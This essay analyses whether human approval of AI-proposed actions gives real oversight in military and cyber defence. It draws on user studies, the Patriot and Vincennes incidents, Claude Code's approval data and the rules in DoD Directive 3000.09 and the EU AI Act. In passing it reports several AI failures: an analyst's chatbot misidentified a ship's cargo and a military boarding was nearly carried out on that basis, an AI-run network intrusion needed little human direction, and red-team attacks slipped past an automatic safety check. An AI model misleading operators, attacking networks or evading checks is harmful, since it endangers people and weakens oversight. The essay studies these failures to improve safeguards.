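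The 25 security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) are handing more work to language models. As they do, their concern is shifting from false alarms to attacks they miss because they rely on the model too much. Approval requests don't protect against this, because a system that asks for approval only before it acts sends no request about an attack it has judged harmless.

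Different styles of explanation also produce different results. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
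| Written reason of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The third style took longer because people examined it, for example by moving a slider to see when the recommendation would change. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. Rajhans had no group without an explanation and did not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. The study can therefore help a designer choose between styles, but it does not show that any of them is better than no explanation.

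Other studies of language models in security work did not measure whether explanations lead to better approvals and rejections. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They used it mainly to understand what they were seeing, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved. The survey also covers Microsoft's trial of its own assistant with 149 novices, who became 7% more accurate. That figure does not measure how often they followed the assistant when it was wrong.

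### A reported 34% fall in disruptions

*Human-in-the-Loop Explainable AI for Reliable Autonomous Cybersecurity Infrastructure* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that a defence system that explained itself to human analysts took 34% fewer unnecessary actions, such as blocking a harmless computer, than a fully automatic version. The system with explanations took 5.7 unnecessary actions per 1,000 alerts over six months, compared with 8.7 for the automatic version in the month before.

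The design cannot show that explanations caused the difference. Adebayo compared one period with another instead of running both versions side by side, so changes in network traffic or the simulated attacks could account for some of it. Five analysts also began reviewing the uncertain cases and the most drastic actions at the same time, and the system learned from their corrections. Analysts who saw only the proposed action might have stopped just as many mistakes. A fair test would have needed a group that reviewed the same requests without explanations.

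Adebayo also does not report how many necessary actions the analysts refused. If they had refused 34% of all proposed actions at random, both unnecessary and necessary actions would have fallen by 34%.

The preprint gives no total number of alerts and no significance test. If there were 1,000 alerts in each period, the difference between about 9 mistakes and 6 could easily be chance, but with 10,000, the difference between 87 and 57 would be hard to explain by chance. At best, the study suggests that combining human review, explanations and retraining is worth testing properly.

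### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem starts with the recommendation, which fixes people's attention on one possibility that the explanation then justifies. Even a contrastive explanation gives only the reasons against the alternative. Miller proposes that the system instead show the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI.

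On the ship, the officer might suggest that the aircraft is an airliner. The system would list the commercial route and the weather radar as evidence for this, and the missing identification signal and the hostile coast as evidence against it. If the officer then suggested an attacker, the system would sort the same facts into evidence for and against that idea. The officer would judge between the two, and would see at once that neither fits all the facts.

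Miller limits the proposal to important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Miller also mentions that only three people in an audience of more than a hundred preferred an adviser who always gives a recommendation. That preference is weak evidence about the quality of decisions, since the participants in Buçinca's experiments liked the most effective methods least.

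*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence. In its experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also under-relied on it slightly more often than those who received a recommendation. Even a small increase in under-reliance can matter, because right proposals are much more common than wrong ones. If the method led the operator to reject 80% of wrong proposals instead of 60%, but also 7% of right ones instead of 5%, it would prevent one more bad action per 100 requests and lose 1.9 more good ones. That would be an improvement when the proposal is to stop the convoy, but not when it is to block a module.

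*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to network attacks. The software picks out the most relevant data about an alert and shows how each item counts for or against each type of attack. Thirteen people, twelve of them new to intrusion detection, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly when they saw all the data and 86.5% when they saw only the software's selection. Seeing only the selection also cut the time per alert from 187 seconds to 142. People using the software did better than the software alone, which was right 75% of the time.

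This result supports showing people less data, but it is weak evidence for leaving out the recommendation. No group received a recommendation, and the gain may have come from the shorter list. When participants could switch between the selection and the full data, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%, although they always did this part last and may have been tired. Each condition had only 52 decisions.

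At least one security team already works in a similar way. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. The developers divided the work this way because the decision depended on local knowledge that the tools lacked.

An approval request cannot fully follow Miller's proposal, because the system has already chosen an action and the operator has to see it before authorising it. Leaving the action out until then also withholds useful information if the system is right 95 times in 100. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasons and the uncertainty rejected 81% of the wrong plans, so a recommendation does not have to produce blind acceptance. But nobody in that experiment worked from evidence alone, so it cannot show whether doing so works better than seeing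 a recommendation.

The data support giving the contrary evidence and the uncertainty, whether or not the system also recommends an action. On whether to recommend at all, they somewhat support Miller's view for people with the time and knowledge to compare hypotheses. A direct test in defence would need both right and wrong proposals and a time limit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment with these features. It varied the explanation, whether the AI was correct and how certain it was, and participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research before the time ran out.

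The order in which the ship's officer receives information offers a compromise. The display can show the evidence on both sides as soon as the radar picks up the aircraft, and the officer can record a first judgement before the system proposes anything. Forming that judgement then takes none of the few minutes left for the decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) explores a similar idea for airline pilots, with a system that helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight instead of appearing only in an emergency.

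The convoy driver cannot prepare in this way, because the driver can see nothing about the modules from the cab until the map goes wrong. The driver therefore still needs the recommendation.

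## When an approval counts as a real decision

One answer to worries about autonomous defence is that a person approves each action. If the request also explains the proposal, the argument goes, that person stays in control. This holds only if the operator:

1. understands the request
2. has time to weigh it
3. can find evidence against the proposal
4. can refuse without penalty

An approval that meets all four conditions can still be a mistake. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasons and the uncertainty still accepted 19% of the wrong plans, but they did make a choice. If any condition is missing, the operator may only be formally approving a decision that the system, or whoever set it up, has already made.

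### Understanding the request

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile. They sent an identification query, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had also classified as a missile, killing the pilot.

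The crew knew what the symbol meant, but they had little idea how often it would be wrong. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. *Patriot System Performance*, a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, says that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Over that many sorties, it would show about two false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly one missile symbol in five would be a friendly aircraft. Someone deciding whether to fire needs to know this share of false alarms, because the error rate per flight describes the same performance but doesn't help with the decision.

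Defenders of human approval can reply that training and better displays would fix this. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. A request could also include the share of similar proposals that turned out to be wrong. If the system has proposed an action only twice, though, no such figure exists, and the request should include that fact instead.

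### Time to weigh it

At 40 seconds each, 90 requests take 3,600 seconds, or the whole hour. A convoy driver would never receive so many, but an analyst who answers for dozens of vehicles might. Even then, the analyst could keep up only if each request arrived exactly as the last one ended. Requests that arrive at random form a queue. If s is the time that each request takes and ρ is the share of the hour that the requests fill, the average wait before the analyst starts on a request is:

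wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 72 | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 81 | 90% | 180 seconds |
| 90 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 81 requests an hour, the average answer comes 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the request, including the time to consider it. The convoy was four minutes from the junction, so a slightly longer queue would make the answer too late. The analyst could catch up by spending 20 seconds on each request, but would then have half as long to look for a reason to refuse.

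Adding a second analyst cuts the average wait from 180 seconds to about 16, if the two share the 81 requests equally. The system can also combine related requests. Closing a port and restarting navigation, for example, are easier to judge as one plan than as two requests several minutes apart.

Neither remedy would have helped the Patriot crew. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Waiting would have produced the missing evidence, but it could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

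### Finding the evidence against it

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that crew members had reported as a descending F-14 fighter. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of the US Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes recordings showing that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly tracked the aircraft, which was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The captain, who was already fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

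The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Crew members read the number on a smaller display and called out what they thought it meant, so the captain heard a mistaken conclusion instead of seeing the readings, and nobody caught the error before the missiles hit. Fogarty thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role in the mistake.

Aegis did not propose the shot, so no approval request failed, but the case still shows that having the right data somewhere on the ship is not enough. A request that put "climbing" and "civilian code" beside the proposal to fire would have given the captain a chance to notice the contradiction. He might still have dismissed it, since Liebhaber and Feher found that officers explain away awkward cues.

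In a more recent case, the written evidence itself was false. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which summarises Lillis and Cohen's CNN story, adds that officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

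Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that military aircraft were already in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. Keating notes that CNN does not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. People stopped the operation, but it is unclear whether they did so through a routine check or by luck.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which may be true of the analyst. But the commanders may not have known that a chatbot had contributed to the analyst's report, in which case they were trusting a colleague rather than a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad officers have always left out where their information came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

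The request should state the source of each claim. "The ship is carrying nuclear components" gives a commander little to question, while "An AI program identified the cargo, and nobody has confirmed it" shows what to check first. The age of the data also matters. Keating reports that outdated data probably led to a US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed more than 150 people, mostly children. In the convoy, the request should give the time and origin of each cue. Any second source should be independent of the first, so two reports that rely on the same chatbot's answer should count as one piece of evidence.

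### Freedom to refuse

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly believed the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating describes the decision as risky and presents Petrov as the kind of person people imagine when they call for human control. A safeguard is weak if it works only when an officer is willing to take such a risk.

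Penalties can distort a decision even if nobody intends them to. The convoy driver should approve a stop only if the probability of an attack is above 0.83. Suppose the driver's blame would be 10 for refusing a stop that proved necessary, but only 1 for approving an unnecessary stop that the system had recommended. With these blame scores as L and C, the formula C / (C + L) gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. A driver trying to avoid blame would therefore approve almost every stop, however clearly the request set out the case against it.

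Commanders can raise operators' threshold for approving a proposal by judging them on what they knew at the time instead of on how things turned out. They can also plant wrong proposals in exercises, so that refusing becomes an ordinary part of the job. These measures would remove fear of the personal consequences of refusing as a reason to approve a bad proposal, but people also approve bad proposals when refusing would have no consequences for them.

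### When approving becomes a habit

The best published figures on habitual approval come from software development. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

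A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most proposals are harmless. An operator with perfect judgement would approve 95% of proposals from a system that was right 95% of the time. Testing how well people review proposals therefore requires including a bad one.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing an ordinary command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check run by a trained program blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

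The automatic check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring every command to pass both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, which raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment. The study also did not compare different explanations, so it does not show whether a better reason would have led more testers to refuse.

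Users were more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they noticed danger. It still suggests that a system should ask about a plan when possible, because a person who has views about a plan may have none about an individual command in it.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode, introduced by Anthropic in March 2026, in which an automatic check replaces most approval requests. In August Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans. The check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the model looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to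 asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A defence system could use a similar check to reduce the number of requests, but an enemy would try to deceive the check. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks, and the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Apollo designed these attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower, but a military network would have to expect difficult attacks.

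Approving out of habit is mainly a danger for the analyst, who answers requests all day. The convoy driver might see one request in a month, so the driver's problem is more likely to be unfamiliarity, and practice would help.

Routine approval has also been reported in war. Keating cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Lavender chose targets to attack, but the people approving its choices had the same task as a defence system's operator.

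### The cost of waiting for an answer

Even an attentive operator takes time, and an automated defence may lose its main advantage while it waits. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) of the US Army Cyber Institute, supports this objection with a recent example. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack in which its model Claude broke into several networks with little human direction. Defenders must now respond to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can generate text.

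If hostile software takes over another computer every 10 seconds, it will take over four more while an analyst spends 40 seconds considering a request. If the request first waits 180 seconds in a queue, the total rises to 22. Even a good explanation increases the total if it takes longer to read.

One option is to approve classes of action in advance. Before the convoy leaves, its commander and a security analyst could agree on a rule: "The defence may close the port of any module that steering and braking do not need, if the probability of an attack is at least 0.5, for up to ten minutes." Unlike the driver on the road, they would have time to understand the rule, look for objections and reject it. But they would have to foresee the circumstances in which it would be used. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were in effect an advance decision of this kind. The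 British inquiry found them too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world when Iraq posed a much narrower threat.

People also make such rules too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let Claude run some commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any program in a common programming language, which is nearly as broad. The new mode ignores rules this broad. A military rule likewise needs limits on the action, the conditions and the duration, and it should expire when the mission ends.

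Another reply is that the system can take a reversible step first and ask about the rest. In the convoy, it could close the media module's port immediately but ask the driver before restarting navigation, because a restart erases the old position estimate. The position error was growing by 60 metres a minute, so closing the port immediately would avoid up to 240 metres of further error before the junction. If the crew can easily restore the module, the harm from a mistaken closure is about 0.2. With a 19/99 chance of a false alarm, the expected harm is only about 0.04.

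However, an attacker can exploit automatic steps. An attacker who learned what makes the defence close a port could fake those signs and make it disconnect one healthy module after another. Each closure would be reversible, but together they could disable the vehicle. The damage would be contained if the system could take only a limited number of steps before asking for approval, much as Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

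The system can also ask the analyst only about actions that would do serious damage if wrong. Suppose that 70 of the 90 hourly requests concern reversible steps and 12 fall under rules approved in advance. The analyst could then spend three minutes on each of the other 8, which would take 24 minutes of the hour. Dotterrer and colleagues note that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at quick tactical choices but struggle with context and unfamiliar networks. The analyst is most useful in those two areas.

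These replies answer most of the objection for networks, where a mild first step usually exists. They answer less of it for a ship under attack by many missiles at once, when the only useful action may be to fire within seconds. The human decision then has to come earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch the system to automatic fire. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriots in 2003 operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced only nine missiles and many friendly aircraft.

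### What the rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires developers to design each weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

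The directive distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself, but an operator can stop it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, these categories roughly match what academics call "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". They are also close to approval by consent and approval by veto.

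The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that engage only materiel targets and defend crewed vessels, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, which a person could not rule on one by one. The department has thus largely accepted the speed objection for this kind of defence.

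The directive requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It does not require an explanation before each approval, so a developer could meet both requirements with good documentation and a clear screen that showed no reason for the shot the system proposed. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the convoy's network defence.

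The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence act that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A future administration would then find the standard harder to withdraw. The quoted provisions concern human judgement and responsibility, and do not mention the system giving a reason for each action it proposes.

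Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the article's unusual explicit mention of this bias. Awareness is a modest aim, since a person can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth request without reading it.

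Article 14 does not require an explanation before each approval either. It mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account. Its one strict rule on approval covers remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article does not require a stated reason. Police and border work may be exempt from this rule.

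The Act would not cover the convoy or the ship. Its exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" makes it unclear whether a system that also protects a civilian port is exempt, and a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog says national security is hard to separate from public security. Many civilian network defences may be exempt for another reason. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but systems used solely for cybersecurity do not, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidelines.

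The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

Some critics think the approver's main function is to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology and its makers, because responsibility falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened.

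In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green says the policies then do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shift responsibility away from the officials and companies that chose it.

Explaining the request could make this worse. If the convoy driver approves a stop that leads to disaster, the log will show that the driver read the reason, saw the uncertainty and pressed "yes", but it may not show that the driver had six seconds to decide or that the system didn't mention that morning's software update.

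Defenders of keeping a human operator answer that somebody must be responsible for the use of force, and that a machine cannot be. Removing the operator would not automatically transfer the blame to the designers, and might leave nobody to answer for the action. The US Department of Defense holds its personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as for using it, so its principles do not place the whole burden on the operator who approves the action. Defenders would therefore protect operators by giving them real control.

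The incidents partly support both sides. After the Vincennes shooting, investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people had made the errors. This fits Elish's pattern, although the captain's screens were also part of the design. After the Tornado shooting, the British inquiry put much of the responsibility on the Patriot's classification criteria, its procedures and the crew's missing communications equipment. Investigators can look beyond the operator if they ask what the operator could have known.

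An operator should answer for a bad approval only to the extent that they understood the proposal, had time to question it, could see what was wrong with it and were free to refuse. If the request was misleading, its designers should answer for that. If the operator received 90 requests an hour, the commander who set the staffing should answer for the lack of time.

Green would require proof even earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm with a human overseer. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed. For an approval request, that would mean testing it with wrong proposals, real operators and a realistic workload before anyone relied on the operators' approvals.
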